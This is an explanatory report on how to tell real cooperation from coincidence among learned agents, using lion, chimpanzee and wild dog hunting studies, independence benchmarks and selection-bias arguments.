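# What behavioral evidence shows that learned agents are cooperating

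## The question, the three tests and the basic terms

Multi-agent learning is a branch of artificial intelligence research in which several programs, called agents, learn in a shared environment, mostly by trial and error. The agents may chase simulated prey, play a cooperative game, set prices in the same market or answer questions as a team of language models. A good joint result does not establish that they cooperate, although people usually describe it that way. Cooperation concerns how agents behave towards one another, and several agents can also do well by each acting alone in the same place. Biologists studying lions and chimpanzees that hunt in groups met this problem decades earlier and developed three behavioral tests for cooperation: whether the animals take different roles, whether each responds to what its partner does, and what happens when a partner is missing.

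Suppose two hunters chase an antelope across open ground, one from the west and one from the south, and an observer has the tracks of all three. The antelope breaks east, both hunters turn east within a second of each other, and the southern one makes the catch. The southern hunter may have seen the western one commit and moved to cut off the escape. That would be coordination, in which agents adjust their actions to one another in time and space. But the tracks would look the same if each hunter had run at the antelope and ignored the other, which is mere co-presence. The antelope's turn explains why both hunters turned together, even though this looks like the best evidence of teamwork. The antelope is then a common cause, and the link between the hunters' tracks is a spurious dependence, a measured link that does not come from either hunter adjusting to the other.

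Albiach-Serrano (2024) points out in *Hunting Roles in Chimpanzees?* that chimpanzees chasing the same monkey can look to a human observer like a team with assigned positions, even if each is only following the monkey and steering around obstacles, including other chimpanzees. Even a pincer movement doesn't require the chasers to adjust to one another. *Social dilemma in foraging behavior and evolution of cooperation by learning* describes simulations in which "lazy" chasers, wandering at random near their own positions, helped the others close a trap.

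In *Additive opportunistic capture explains group hunting benefits in African wild dogs*, Hubel, Myatt and colleagues (2016) studied a species with a reputation for highly cooperative hunting. They put GPS and motion-sensor collars on all six adults of one pack in Botswana and logged 1,119 high-speed chases. In 60% of the chases that involved three or more dogs, several dogs ran in the same general direction, which might well look like a joint pursuit from a vehicle. But no dog clearly blocked or converged from another side, and most runs did not end with the dogs in one place. The researchers think each dog's path most likely depended on whatever prey it had met. The study covered only one pack, in woodland, so it does not settle how wild dogs hunt on open plains.

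### How agents learn, and what a shared reward leaves open

A learned agent is a program whose behavior comes from training; nobody wrote it out by hand. The usual method is reinforcement learning. At each step the agent receives an observation, chooses an action, and gets back a number, the reward, along with a new observation. Its policy is the rule that turns what it observes into an action. Formally, a policy π assigns a probability to every action a in every state s, and training searches for the policy with the largest expected value of

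r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …,

where rₜ is the reward at step t and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. In Tsutsui, Tanaka and colleagues (2024), in *Collaborative hunting in artificial agents with deep reinforcement learning*, for example, a simulated predator observes positions and velocities, chooses a direction in which to accelerate, and earns +1 for touching the prey and −1 for leaving the arena.

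Those predators learned independently, which means that each one's training loop treated the others as part of the environment, much like the walls. Training will make a predator's policy depend on its partner's position if that raises the reward, and otherwise may leave that input unused.

Designers often give the whole team one shared reward, but this does not guarantee that every agent will learn to work with the others. When one agent does something useful while another does something unhelpful, both receive the same signal, as Du, Leibo and colleagues (2023) explain in *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning*. Researchers call the difficulty of working out which agent earned the reward the credit assignment problem, and one of its results is the "lazy agent". According to *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2018), once one agent has a policy that works, any experiment by a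 second agent risks disrupting it, so the second learns to do nothing. Pina, De Silva and Artaud (2023) therefore warn in *Discovering Causality for Efficient Cooperation in Multi-Agent Environments* that a team may solve its task without cooperative behavior having emerged. *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (2025) reports lazy agents among language models too.

A shared reward can be enough for agents to learn to work as a team. *Avalon-M1* (2026) trained every language-model agent on one collective signal, with no individual credit, and the agents learned roles and a hierarchy, although the system started them with a chief executive who hires specialists. The clearest evidence on what reward implies about cooperation comes from *s³* (Jha, Faria and colleagues, 2026), which trained teams of four copies of a small language model on two tasks. In one, each agent held a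 private number and the team had to produce the full sorted list. Teams with a shared reward succeeded 93% of the time. When each agent was rewarded only for its own correct list, success was 13%, because sending one's number helped only the others and many agents stopped doing it. In the other task, agents searched a maze of rooms for one exit. Selfishly rewarded teams did about as well as shared-reward teams, since each agent could use its teammates' reports to reach the exit itself. An observer therefore cannot tell from the reward alone whether agents are exchanging useful information or ignoring one another, because either can happen under selfish or shared rewards.

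A team's score alone does not show whether its agents are cooperating. In *Coordination Matters*, Cardei, Landers and Doryab (2026) compared trained teams that had to divide tasks scattered over a map, and counted how often two agents picked the same task at once. Teams with nearly identical scores differed substantially in how they coordinated. Adding an explicit penalty for picking the same task changed the agents' behavior but barely changed the task score.

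### Two scales of acting together

The terms for finer distinctions come largely from *Hunting Behavior of Wild Chimpanzees in the Taï National Park*, a study by Boesch and Boesch (1989) of chimpanzees that hunt monkeys in the rainforest of Côte d'Ivoire. They classed a chimpanzee that only watches from the ground, however closely, as a bystander. It becomes a hunter when it climbs to the height of the monkeys and orients itself towards them. A group hunt needs at least two hunters acting at the same time against the same prey or group of prey.

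They then sorted group hunts into four levels. In similarity, the hunters direct similar actions at the same prey, but the actions are not related in time or space. In synchrony, each hunter tries to relate its actions to the others' in time, for instance by starting together or matching speed. In coordination, the hunters also relate their actions in space, by approaching from different directions or adjusting their positions. In collaboration, they perform different, complementary actions, such as driving the prey and blocking its escape.

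Albiach-Serrano revised this scale to review experiments with captive primates, and divided its lower part into three levels. At the first, an animal acts independently of its partner. At the second, it is more likely to act when a partner is present, and at the third, when the partner does a particular thing. Coordination and collaboration come above these. One experiment used a box too heavy for a single chimpanzee. In the pairs that solved it, the trained animal took account of whether its partner was near the apparatus, which fits the second level. In another experiment, a food dispenser needed two levers pulled at once, and an adult waited to pull until the juvenile did, which fits the third.

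| What the two hunters do | Boesch and Boesch | Albiach-Serrano |
|---|---|---|
| Both run at the prey and neither minds the other | similarity | independent |
| One is likelier to hunt when the other is there | no separate level | presence-dependent |
| One acts when the other acts | synchrony (roughly) | action-dependent |
| Each adjusts to the other in time and space | coordination | coordination |
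| They do so in different, complementary roles | collaboration | collaboration |

The extra steps matter for machines because a policy can respond to its partner's presence without taking account of what the partner is doing. For example, a policy that speeds up whenever a second agent is on the screen would do so even if that agent were running in circles.

The wider literature uses these terms inconsistently. *Interspecific Communicative and Coordinated Hunting between Groupers and Giant Moray Eels*, a study of reef fish, reserves "true coordination" for hunts in which the animals take different roles, which the chimpanzee researchers would call collaboration. In this report, coordination means mutual adjustment, and collaboration means coordination with complementary roles.

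### Benefit, mechanism and intention

"Cooperation" has two meanings that do not always apply together. In evolutionary biology, the term concerns benefit. Following W. D. Hamilton, an animal cooperates if its act improves the survival and reproduction of both itself and the recipient. *Cooperative Hunting Roles Among Tai Chimpanzees* (Boesch 2002) lists mutualism, kin selection and reciprocity as theories of how such behavior evolves. These theories aim to explain who gains and why cheats do not take over. The other meaning concerns mechanism, or what the animals do to and with each other during a hunt.

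Boesch and Boesch saw that defining cooperation by its benefit leads to a paradox. Two populations could hunt with the same elaborate division of labor, yet only the one whose catch increased as a result would count as cooperating. They therefore used "cooperation" for animals acting together towards a common goal, and "cooperation sensu Hamilton" where they could also show a gain over lone hunters. Conversely, Hubel and colleagues found no coordination in the wild dogs' chases, although pack members ate more regularly because they shared their kills.

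With learned agents the benefit is seldom in doubt, because the training log records the reward. The mechanism does need evidence, and behavior can answer some questions about it. We can test whether an agent acts differently when its partner does, whether and how much worse the group does without a given member, and whether the members do different things that fit together. None of these tests requires a view on whether the agent has a joint goal in mind. The definitions in the animal literature are less careful about this. "Tries to relate" already requires the observer to judge an aim, and Boesch goes further and holds that hunters in different roles must each consider the others' perspectives. The simulated predators of Tsutsui and colleagues divided into chasers and blockers without any built-in mechanism for modelling another mind, which suggests that different roles may come with an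 understanding of the partner but do not prove it.

### The three tests

Role differentiation means stable or situation-dependent differences in what each member of a group does. Observers have reported it in lions and in chimpanzees, though its interpretation in chimpanzees is in dispute. If one hunter regularly drives and another regularly waits on the escape route, they are not all doing the same thing side by side, which rules out similarity, but each could still be following a fixed habit. An agent trained to sit at the northern edge will sit there whatever its partner does, and if the partner happens to chase prey north, the pair will look well organized. The lazy agent also technically has a different role from the agent that does the work. Roles are stronger evidence of cooperation when they put the individual at a disadvantage. According to the reef-fish study, a true role may lower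 an individual's own chance of the catch, which a hunter out for itself has no reason to accept. Under a shared reward the blocker gives up nothing, so roles are weaker evidence in machines than in animals.

Contingent responding bears more directly on the question. An agent responds contingently if it acts differently when its partner acts differently, all else being equal. Capuchin monkeys failed this test in a task that needed two animals to act together. Boesch reports that each capuchin learned the action by itself and performed it so often that two sometimes acted at the same time and got the food, but nobody ever saw one wait for the other. The condition "all else being equal" is hard to meet in the forest, because a partner's move also moves the prey, and a hunter that reacts to the prey will seem to react to the partner. In a simulation, an experimenter can rule this out by holding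 the prey still and changing only the partner. Even then, the response may be trivial. A hunter that swerves to avoid a collision responds to its partner without helping anyone.

Partner removal compares behavior or success with and without a given partner. It shows whether that partner makes a difference, though the difference may have little to do with coordination. Boesch describes a baboon troop in Kenya whose top-ranking male was the main hunter. After he lost his rank, the new top male stole all his catches. The deposed male stopped hunting, and so did the others. An observer who knew only that hunting collapsed when the lead hunter quit might infer that a team had broken up, but the change was in who got the meat. Partner replacement is more controlled because the experimenter swaps the partner for another agent, or its behavior for another behavior, and keeps everything else the same.

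### What a group would catch without cooperating

A fall in success after removal is hard to read for an even plainer reason. Two hunters who ignore each other will still catch more between them than one. The independence benchmark puts a number on this. Let a lone hunter succeed with probability p, and so fail with probability 1 − p. If n hunters try independently, the chance that all of them fail is (1 − p)ⁿ, and the chance that at least one succeeds is

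1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

With p = 0.2 and n = 3, all three hunters fail with probability 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512, so the group succeeds with probability 0.488. That is more than double a lone hunter's probability, although no hunter has adjusted to another. Removing one hunter lowers it to 0.36, even though there was no cooperation to lose. Tsutsui and colleagues use this formula as the baseline for their predators, citing the biologists Craig Packer and Lore Ruttan. Language-model researchers call the same expression "best-of-N".

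The chimpanzee counts show why the success rate expected from independent hunters is worth calculating. Boesch and Boesch saw lone hunters succeed in 1 hunt of 6 and groups of three in 6 of 14, and they took the rise in success with group size as evidence of cooperation in Hamilton's sense. But with p = 1/6, the formula gives three independent hunters a 42% success rate, close to the observed 43%. This doesn't show that the chimpanzees hunted independently, because six solitary hunts are far too few to estimate p reliably, and the one lone success involved a monkey that had fallen into the lower branches while struggling with others. Lone hunters also tended to follow the monkeys slowly until others joined, and to give up if nobody came, so their success rate is a poor estimate of what they would achieve alone at full effort.

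The formula rests on assumptions, and each can fail in a way that imitates cooperation or hides it.

The benchmark of 0.488 assumes that all three hunters are equally skilled, each succeeding 20% of the time. If one hunter succeeds half the time and the other two 5% of the time each, the average is still 0.2, but the chance that at least one succeeds when they hunt independently is 1 − 0.5 × 0.95 × 0.95, or about 0.55. This group would beat the benchmark without any teamwork.

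This calculation assumes that the hunters' attempts are independent. Success rises if prey fleeing one hunter run into the path of another, even though neither hunter has adjusted, and it falls if hunters get in each other's way. Differences between hunts also matter. If half the prey can be caught with probability 0.4 and the other half cannot be caught at all, a lone hunter's average success rate is 0.2, and three independent hunters reach 0.39. Applying the calculation to the lone hunter's average gives 0.49, so a team that scored 0.45 would appear to fall short even though it did better than independent hunters.

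The formula also assumes that all the hunters chase the same prey and that one catch is enough for success, but the wild dogs often chased several animals at once. Hubel and colleagues put the individual kill rate at 0.155 per chase and found that group kills rose with the number of dogs, but no faster than that rate multiplied by the number running. For three dogs, multiplying gives 0.465, while the formula gives 0.397. The multiplied figure is correct for the expected number of kills but somewhat too high for the chance of at least one, so comparing that chance against it could hide a modest benefit of coordination. They also tested more directly whether an individual dog killed more often when hunting with others, and found no evidence that it did.

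With learned agents, it is better to run the benchmark than to calculate it. Jha and colleagues trained single agents on the maze task with matched budgets, ran several separately, and counted a success if any one found the exit. With four agents, the communicating team's advantage was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons; with six, it was about seven percentage points. They also tested teams that kept the shared reward but could not send messages. With four agents, success fell by 19 points, and the agents overlapped nearly twice as much in the rooms they explored. Each agent searched its own copy of the maze, so no moving prey could have linked their behavior. However, the silent agents all had the same ordered list of doors and tended to start at the top. They succeeded less often when the exit was behind the second door and much less often when it was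 behind the third, while the communicating teams did about equally well wherever it was.

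## Lions hunting in Etosha and the Serengeti

Lions are unusual among cats because both sexes live in stable groups. Related females form a pride, which keeps splitting into smaller parties and merging again (Palmer, Borrego and Packer, in Srinivasan and Würsig 2023, *Social Strategies of Carnivorous Mammalian Predators*). A lioness therefore hunts with different companions on different nights, so an observer can compare her behavior with and without a particular partner. Much of the evidence on how lions hunt together comes from two national parks, Etosha in Namibia and the Serengeti in Tanzania. Etosha lionesses spread out around their prey and seem to adjust their positions to one another, whereas Serengeti lions often leave the hunting to their companions.

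### Wings and centers

The Etosha evidence comes from *Cooperative hunting in lions* (Stander, 1992). From 1984 to 1988, Stander followed four prides on open plains with little cover. The lions hunted almost entirely at night, so he watched them with night glasses or a red-filtered lamp from a vehicle 20 to 100 meters away. He identified most of them by brand marks. He analyzed 486 group hunts, nearly all of springbok, zebra or wildebeest.

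Stander recorded each lioness's position when the first one charged or the prey fled, as one of seven, A to G, around the prey. D is on the side from which the group approached, with C and E on either side of it, B and F further around, and A and G furthest. He called A and B the left wing, F and G the right wing, and C to E the center. In a typical hunt, the lionesses on the wings circled the prey while those in the center lay and waited. He roughly estimated that wing lionesses stalked 320 meters on average and center lionesses 30.

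Individual lionesses preferred particular positions. The Okondeka pride, which accounted for 398 of the 486 hunts, had seven adult lionesses. One mostly took the left wing, three the center and three the right wing. Stander saw only 20 to 39 hunts in each of the other prides, but lionesses there also differed in the positions they took. Lionesses that hunted in the center weighed 143 kilograms on average, and those on the wings weighed 131, so build may influence position.

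In *A multidimensional framework for studying social predation strategies*, Lang and Farine put these lions in their highest category of specialization, for animals that keep the same role from hunt to hunt. Animals that swap roles rank lower. This order suits a scale of specialization, but ranking by evidence of coordination would nearly reverse it, since a fixed role may be only a habit. We would have better evidence of coordination if a lioness gave up her usual place when a companion turned up somewhere unexpected.

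### Lionesses 34 and 39

In 145 of the Okondeka hunts only two lionesses were present, numbers 34 and 39. Lioness 34 usually took the left wing and 39 the center, which could just be two fixed habits side by side. But both of them varied, and their variations went together:

| Position of 34 | Hunts | 39 left of D | 39 at D | 39 right of D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (left wing) | 47 | 0 | 34 | 13 |
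| B (left wing) | 56 | 0 | 17 | 39 |
| C (left of D) | 13 | 0 | 0 | 13 |
| E (right of D) | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| F (right wing) | 16 | 13 | 3 | 0 |
| G (right wing) | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

In the 116 hunts where lioness 34 was on the left, lioness 39 was always at position D or to the right of it. In the 29 hunts where 34 was on the right, 39 was at B or C, both on the left, in 24 and at D in the other five. If each lioness had followed her own preferences and ignored the other, 34 should also have been on the left in about 19 of the 24 hunts where 39 was at B or C, but she was on the right in all of them.

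Lion 39's position varied with lion 34's specific position, as well as with the side 34 was on. When 34 went all the way round to A, 39 was usually at D. When 34 stopped at B, 39 was usually one place further along, at E. When 34 was at C, 39 was never at D. These positions kept the two roughly opposite each other. Stander thinks they were trying to keep the prey on a straight line between them, so that an animal bolting from one would run towards the other.

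So two fixed habits cannot explain the table. The two lionesses' positions were linked, possibly because one lioness adjusted to the other.

### How leaving out hunts can create a link

One possible explanation is how Stander chose his hunts. He counted a hunt as cooperative only if every lioness present stared at the prey and at least one did not stalk straight towards it. He set aside 233 hunts in which a lioness hunted alone or the whole group stalked straight towards the prey.

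A rule like this can produce a correlation between animals that ignore each other. Suppose two lionesses, X and Y, each toss a coin to decide whether to circle the prey or go straight at it. In 100 hunts, both will circle in about 25, both will go straight in about 25, and they will do different things in about 50. If the analyst drops the 25 in which both went straight, then in the remaining hunts Y circles every time X goes straight, but only half the time when X circles. Dropping those hunts makes Y seem to fill whatever role X leaves open, even though the coins were independent. Statisticians call this Berkson's paradox.

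The distortion is worst for pairs, such as lionesses 34 and 39. If four lionesses each toss a coin to decide whether to circle or go straight, the rule removes only one hunt in 16, and Y circles 57% of the time when X goes straight, compared with 50% when X circles.

In 122 of the hunts in their table, however, 34 ended up on a wing. If 34 circled to get there, the hunt qualified whatever 39 did, so the rule cannot have affected where 39 ended up. This assumes that a lioness on a wing had always taken an indirect route, which fits the typical routes Stander drew. The pattern still holds in these hunts. In the 103 with 34 on the left wing, 39 was never left of D. In the 19 with 34 on the right wing, 39 was left of D in 14 and at D in five. The exclusion rule may well have distorted the other 23 hunts, and it may help to explain why 34 never appears at D.

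The lionesses' starting positions could also explain the pattern, and this alternative is harder to dismiss. If two lionesses walk towards a herd side by side and each fans out on her own side, they will end up on opposite sides without either adjusting to the other. Lioness 34 would only have to walk on the left most nights and on the right on some. The coding could add to this effect because D depends on the point from which the group approached. If that point lies between two lionesses, one is on the left and the other on the right by definition. Stander's analysis doesn't compare final positions with starting ones or show who moved first. Stronger evidence of cooperation would be 34 changing course in the middle of a stalk and 39 then shifting to match while the prey stands still.

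### When the left wing was away

Lioness 40's hunts come close to a partner-removal test because the pride's ordinary splitting and merging meant that she sometimes hunted with lioness 34 and sometimes without her. Across 89 observations, 40 hunted on the right wing when 34 was present and held the left, but more often on the left when 34 was absent. Stander concluded that 34 had first claim on the left-hand positions and that 40 adjusted her own position accordingly.

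This is good evidence against a fixed habit in lioness 40, but weaker evidence that she was responding to 34 in particular, because hunting groups did not form at random. The comparison pools hunts with various other companions. If the pride's other right-wing lionesses were present more often when 34 was away, 40 may have moved left to make room for them, which would still be an adjustment to a partner. The cooperative reading would be weaker if 34's absences fell in a particular season or part of the range, since 40 might then have been responding to the terrain or the prey. Even at face value, the comparison shows only that 34's presence mattered, whereas the pair data suggest a response to what a partner was doing.

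Not every lioness adjusted her position to those of the others. Stander followed a young female, number 73, from 18 months old, when she began to hunt with the pride, to 30 months. She preferred the wings, especially the right, and her positions had no significant relation to those of her mother or of two other lionesses who were usually present. Stander suggests that cubs learn to hunt by watching all the adults. He says that 73's roles were very different from her mother's, though his test found no significant difference.

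Lioness 73 is a weak control for whether the selection rule creates links. The same rule applied to her hunts and no link appeared, but her mother and the other two lionesses were with her in 70 hunts, and the rule has little effect in groups of four or more. Her case does show that a lioness can hunt in a group that an observer would class as coordinated without measurably adjusting to the companions tested, so we can infer little about any one member from the group's label.

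### Which hunts the success rates cover

Stander found that Okondeka hunts succeeded more often when more of the lionesses were in their preferred category of position, wing or center. The success rate was 17% when more than half were and 7% when fewer than half were. Larger groups also did better, but the effect of position remained after he controlled for group size.

This result could arise without any benefit from teamwork. Stander recorded positions at the moment the hunters charged or the prey fled. A lioness on the wing needs time to circle several hundred meters. If a zebra notices her halfway and runs, the hunt probably fails, and Stander would have recorded her short of the wing position. Early detection would then cause both the failure and the "wrong" position. The comparison also relies on a small number of kills, since 7% of 61 hunts is about four.

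Other percentages from the same study often appear next to these, but they cover different hunts:

| Success rate | Hunts |
|---|---|
| 27% | coordinated group hunts |
| 17% | 337 Okondeka hunts with more than half in preferred roles |
| 7% | 61 Okondeka hunts with fewer than half in preferred roles |
| 14% | 233 hunts by lone lionesses or by groups that all stalked straight in |
| 2.3% | lone lionesses, in one passage specifically on large, fast prey |

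The last row lets us estimate how often Etosha lionesses would succeed if they hunted independently. A lone lioness fails in 97.7% of hunts, and groups averaged 3.6 lionesses. The chance that all of them would fail is 0.977 to the power 3.6, or 0.92, so independent hunters in an average group should succeed in about 8% of hunts. Coordinated groups succeeded in 27%, more than three times as often.

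The comparison is less decisive than it looks because both numbers are uncertain. If the 27% success rate applied to the 486 hunts in the position study, those hunts would have produced 131 successes. The Okondeka pride's 398 hunts produced only about 62, so the remaining 88 would have had to produce 69, which is hard to believe. The 27% must come from a different set of hunts. The Okondeka pride's own rate was between 15% and 16%, which is still about twice the benchmark.

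The 2.3% success rate for lone hunters is a bigger worry. The smallest sample that could give this figure is one kill in 43 hunts, yet Stander also says that lone hunts were only 1% of the total. His companion paper, *Foraging Dynamics of Lions in a Semiarid Environment* (1992), reports 920 attempts to capture prey, and 1% of those is nine. The two percentages must come from different counts. If the 2.3% was one kill in 43 hunts, a 95% confidence interval for the lone success rate would run up to about 12%. A true rate of 4.6% would be enough for independent hunters to match the Okondeka pride, and 8.4% would let them reach 27%. Lone hunters were also rare in Etosha, and a lioness who hunts alone may not be typical.

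The groups that all stalked straight in are perhaps a better comparison, because they had no visible division of roles. These groups and the lone lionesses together succeeded about 14% of the time, so if the lone lionesses really did so badly, the groups must have done better than 14%. That is above the 8% benchmark, which suggests that much of the gap between 8% and 27% is not due to lionesses taking wing and center roles. The rest may be, but lionesses presumably had a reason for circling some prey and rushing other prey, and that reason could also affect success.

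The lion chapter in Srinivasan and Würsig mistakenly gives 73% as the success rate of cooperative hunters in Etosha. The figure comes from Stander's paper, which reports that in successful cooperative hunts, lionesses made 73% of captures from ambush, lying in wait for prey that was fleeing from another lioness.

### When it pays to help

Lone lions succeed much more often in the Serengeti than in Etosha. Stander cites success rates of 11% to 29% for lone lions in parts of East Africa. The zoologist George Schaller reported in 1972 that a lone Serengeti lioness needed about six hunts for one success and a group about three. This doubling is almost exactly what the independence benchmark predicts for a pair, since two lionesses who each succeed one time in six and ignore each other will succeed between them 31% of the time. People took the doubling as an advantage of hunting together, and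 in a sense it is, but two lionesses hunting independently would gain almost the same advantage.

Packer and Ruttan used game theory in 1988 to work out when a lion should help at all. A stripped-down version of the argument goes like this. Your companion is already hunting and will succeed with probability H₁. If you help, the probability rises to H₂. Either way the two of you split one carcass. Helping therefore earns you

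(H₂ − H₁)/2

of a carcass, minus the energy and the risk of getting hurt. If your companion would catch a warthog 60% of the time unaided, your help cannot be worth more than a fifth of a warthog, even if it makes success certain. If she would succeed 2% of the time, it could be worth nearly half a carcass. In a bigger group your share is smaller, so staying put is more tempting. Packer and Ruttan expected lions to cooperate more where solitary success is low, and to "cheat", eating from kills they did not help to make, where it is high.

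Low solitary success makes it possible, but not certain, that a lioness gains by helping another hunt. At Etosha, where the solitary success rate is 2.3%, a second lioness who simply hunted alongside the first would raise the pair's chance by a little over two percentage points, which is worth about a hundredth of a carcass to her. Joining is worth the effort only if the two do much better together than two independent hunters would. The theory therefore gives Etosha lionesses a reason to coordinate, which makes Stander's account more plausible but doesn't substitute for observing them coordinate.

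### Refraining, conforming and pursuing

In *Group hunting behaviour of lions*, Scheel and Packer (1991) looked for cheating among lions in the Serengeti. They measured how much each lion took part in 64 group hunts of four prey species. They fitted a finite mixture model, which treats the measurements as coming from several overlapping types of behavior and estimates the probability that each lion belongs to each type. They found three types: refrainers, which took no part; conformers, which took an active part in groups whose members behaved similarly; and pursuers, which took an active part in groups whose members behaved differently from one another.

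Males refrained more than females and pursued less. Lions of both sexes refrained more in hunts of warthog, which appears easier to catch, and less in hunts of zebra and buffalo. Cheating fitted best of the explanations Scheel and Packer considered, and Packer and Ruttan's model predicts the link with prey. The link also counts against the idea that refrainers were tired or unwell, since that should not depend on what the others were chasing. But lions might also refrain more in warthog hunts because the hunt is over before they can get up and join in, or because an extra lion would only get in the way.

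Most studies of lions used the number present as the size of the hunting group. Boesch, who also worked on chimpanzees, calls this misleading because it mixes hunters with non-hunters. Counting non-hunters sets the independence benchmark too high. If four lions are present and two refrain, the calculation should use two. With a solitary success rate of 20%, that lowers the expected success from 59% to 36%. A pair that coordinated well enough to reach 50% would beat the correct benchmark, but if counted as a group of four, it would appear to fall short.

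Pursuing is the category closest to what Stander calls cooperative hunting, and he treats the two as equivalent. But pursuing requires only that the active lions behave differently from each other. One lion might run left because she started on the left, and another might hang back because she is slow. Both would count as pursuers even though neither had adjusted to any other lion.

### A center that barely moves

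In Etosha, lionesses playing center stalked 30 meters on average, while those on the wings stalked ten times as far. By distance alone, a center looks like a refrainer. Stander notes that the Serengeti refrainers also stalked very short distances and took no part in the final stages of the hunt. The same problem arises when training agents in a simulation, because a blocker waiting in the right place and a lazy agent produce similar tracks.

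In the Okondeka pride, centers joined another lioness's chase 48 times and started one themselves 28 times. They made 34 captures, 29 from ambush and five after a rush. Wings started 66 chases and made most of their captures by rushing. Stander's text gives the wings 26 captures, though the entries in his table add up to 36. On either count, the centers made about half the catches despite hardly stalking, so they were not behaving like cheats.

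A capture from ambush doesn't prove that the lioness chose her place with her companion in mind, since a springbok will occasionally run into any lioness lying in the grass. To tell a center from a lioness who was just lucky, we need to know whether her position was better than chance and whether it depended on the wings. Lioness 39 is the best case, since she was mostly a center and her position shifted with 34's. It would help to know how often the wings succeeded with no center waiting, but Stander does not report this.

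He reports that every lioness took part in all 486 hunts, and later writers have contrasted this with the cheating in the Serengeti. The contrast is partly due to how he defined hunts and participation. He included a hunt only if all the lionesses stared at the prey with an alert posture, and he counted a lioness who stared and then stayed where she was as a participant. If a lioness dozed through a hunt, that hunt was left out of the sample. Cheating may well have been rarer in Etosha, as the theory predicts, but the study could not have found much of it. Scoring lions in both parks by the same rule would show whether it was rarer.

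### Springbok and gazelle

Packer, who ran the Serengeti research for decades, accepts that the Etosha lions cooperate. In an interview published by Sridhar (2021) as *Revisiting Packer et al. 1990*, he says Etosha lions need to work together to catch springbok, while Serengeti lions "never cooperate to catch a Thomson's gazelle", which is about the same size. If so, cooperation depends on how hard the prey is to catch in a given place, and can't be predicted from the species of hunter or the size of the prey alone. Stander watched four prides in Etosha, not one group as Packer says, but the evidence that lionesses adjust to each other all comes from the Okondeka pride, and most of it from lioness 34 and her partners.

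The latest Serengeti work does not change this contrast. Fryxell, Mduma and colleagues (2025), in *Fission-Fusion Group Dynamics and Cooperative Hunting Stabilise Social Carnivore Populations*, asked how large prides can persist when lions searching together cover the same ground. In their models, either cooperative hunting or splitting into small parties could sustain a large pride. Serengeti prides typically do split up, and the researchers see little evidence of cooperation except in hunts of Cape buffalo, so they conclude that splitting is the main reason large prides persist. Hughes (2026), in *The Secret Lives of Serengeti Lions*, a University of Guelph article on the study, goes further, saying that the model ruled out cooperation for these lions. Twelve years of radio-collar data on group sizes cannot really rule it out, because they don't record whether one lioness changed course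 when another did.

Even the buffalo exception may involve less coordination than the word "cooperate" suggests. According to the chapter in Srinivasan and Würsig, other lions typically "pile on" once the first has attacked. They are responding to a partner's action, and their response may be essential, since there are no records of a lone lioness even attempting a buffalo. But no lion needs to take a particular position or a different role. According to the same chapter, the evidence for complex hunting roles in lions comes only from Etosha.

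The University of Konstanz's *Cooperation in collective action* describes a project that aims to add to this evidence by putting GPS collars on entire prides in several habitats and recording their movements and calls together. The tracks could show where each lioness started, who moved first and whether the others then changed course, which can't be determined from Stander's final positions. But collars on the lions alone would not track the prey, and two lionesses who turn at the same moment may be responding to the same springbok rather than to each other.

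## Chimpanzee hunts, their roles and the loss of lead hunters

Habit may explain part of what looks like teamwork among Etosha lionesses, because they keep to favorite positions. It is a much weaker explanation for chimpanzees in the Taï forest, which change roles from one hunt to the next and sometimes during one. But the chimpanzees hunt monkeys in the treetops, and every move by one hunter changes what the monkeys do, so the monkeys can easily be a common cause of the hunters' movements.

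Researchers at Taï have described what each chimpanzee does during a hunt, and many of them interpret this as teamwork. Researchers at Gombe in Tanzania and Kanyawara in Uganda have studied whether hunts happen when certain males are missing, and they mostly think the males hunt for themselves.

### Driver, blocker, chaser, ambusher

The usual prey is the red colobus, a monkey that lives 40 to 50 meters up and can sit on branches too thin for a chimpanzee. In Boesch's description of a Taï hunt, the chimpanzees approach silently and stand under the troop, looking up. One climbs slowly to about five meters. When the monkeys notice him, he rushes up and they start to move. He is now the driver, and he follows the monkeys to keep them moving in one direction, without trying to catch up. If some break away to the side, a blocker climbs a tree in their path. A chaser goes after a monkey as fast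 as he can. The ambusher runs ahead on the ground, climbs a tree the monkeys have not reached, and rushes at the first one to enter it. Even if he misses, he may turn it back towards the others or force it down into the lower canopy, where chimpanzees move faster than monkeys.

Boesch compared Taï with Gombe and with Mahale, another Tanzanian site:

| Site | Lone hunts | Group hunts | Group hunts scored as collaborative |
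|---|---|---|---|
| Taï | 52 | 274 | 211 (77%) |
| Gombe | 55 | 31 | 6 (19%) |
| Mahale | 14 | 37 | 0 |

Different observers collected the data in these rows, and the Gombe row combines two years of colobus hunts with a year of baboon hunts. Boesch also scored each hunt by the highest level of organization seen in it, so a long hunt has more chances to reach a high score than a short one. According to Boesch, lone hunters at Gombe make a catch in about half their attempts, in under four minutes, because the trees are only about 15 meters high and the monkeys have few ways out. Lone hunters at Taï need more than five times as long. Gombe chimpanzees therefore have less to gain from teamwork, much as Serengeti lions have less to gain than Etosha lions. Busse, in *Do Chimpanzees Hunt Cooperatively?*, gives a lower success rate for single males at Gombe in 1973 and 1974, 6 hunts out of 19, but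 even at that rate, at least one of two males hunting independently would make a catch more than half the time.

The data on roles come from 248 Taï hunts between 1987 and 1995, in which 13 males made 1,402 hunting movements. Driving accounted for 40% of them, chasing for 27% and ambushing for 21%, which leaves about 12% for blocking. Every male took on all four roles.

### From different roles to collaboration

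Boesch concludes that the Taï chimpanzees collaborate. Laid out in steps, the argument goes roughly like this:

1. In most group hunts, different chimpanzees do different things.
2. Their actions fit together. The driver sends monkeys towards the ambusher, and the group catches more than it would if everyone simply chased.
3. Each chimpanzee chooses his action because of what the others are doing.
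4. He can do this only if he understands what the others see and how they will act.

The conclusion that the hunters collaborate requires only the first three claims, not the fourth, which is about chimpanzee minds.

That different chimpanzees do different things is almost certainly true, but it is a weak test. Suppose three hunters make one move each, and each picks a role blindly, at the frequencies Boesch recorded. The chance that all three pick the same role is

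0.40³ + 0.27³ + 0.21³ + 0.12³ ≈ 0.09,

so 91% of these hunts would contain at least two roles, although nobody had looked at anybody else. Real hunts averaged between five and six moves, which makes a mixture of roles even likelier. Boesch did ask for more than a mixture, since the roles had to be complementary. But that leaves a good deal to the observer's judgment, and so do the roles themselves. Young males do a lot of the driving, and young males are also afraid of adult colobus, which attack them. A ten-year-old who follows the monkeys but hangs back because he is scared could look just like a driver.

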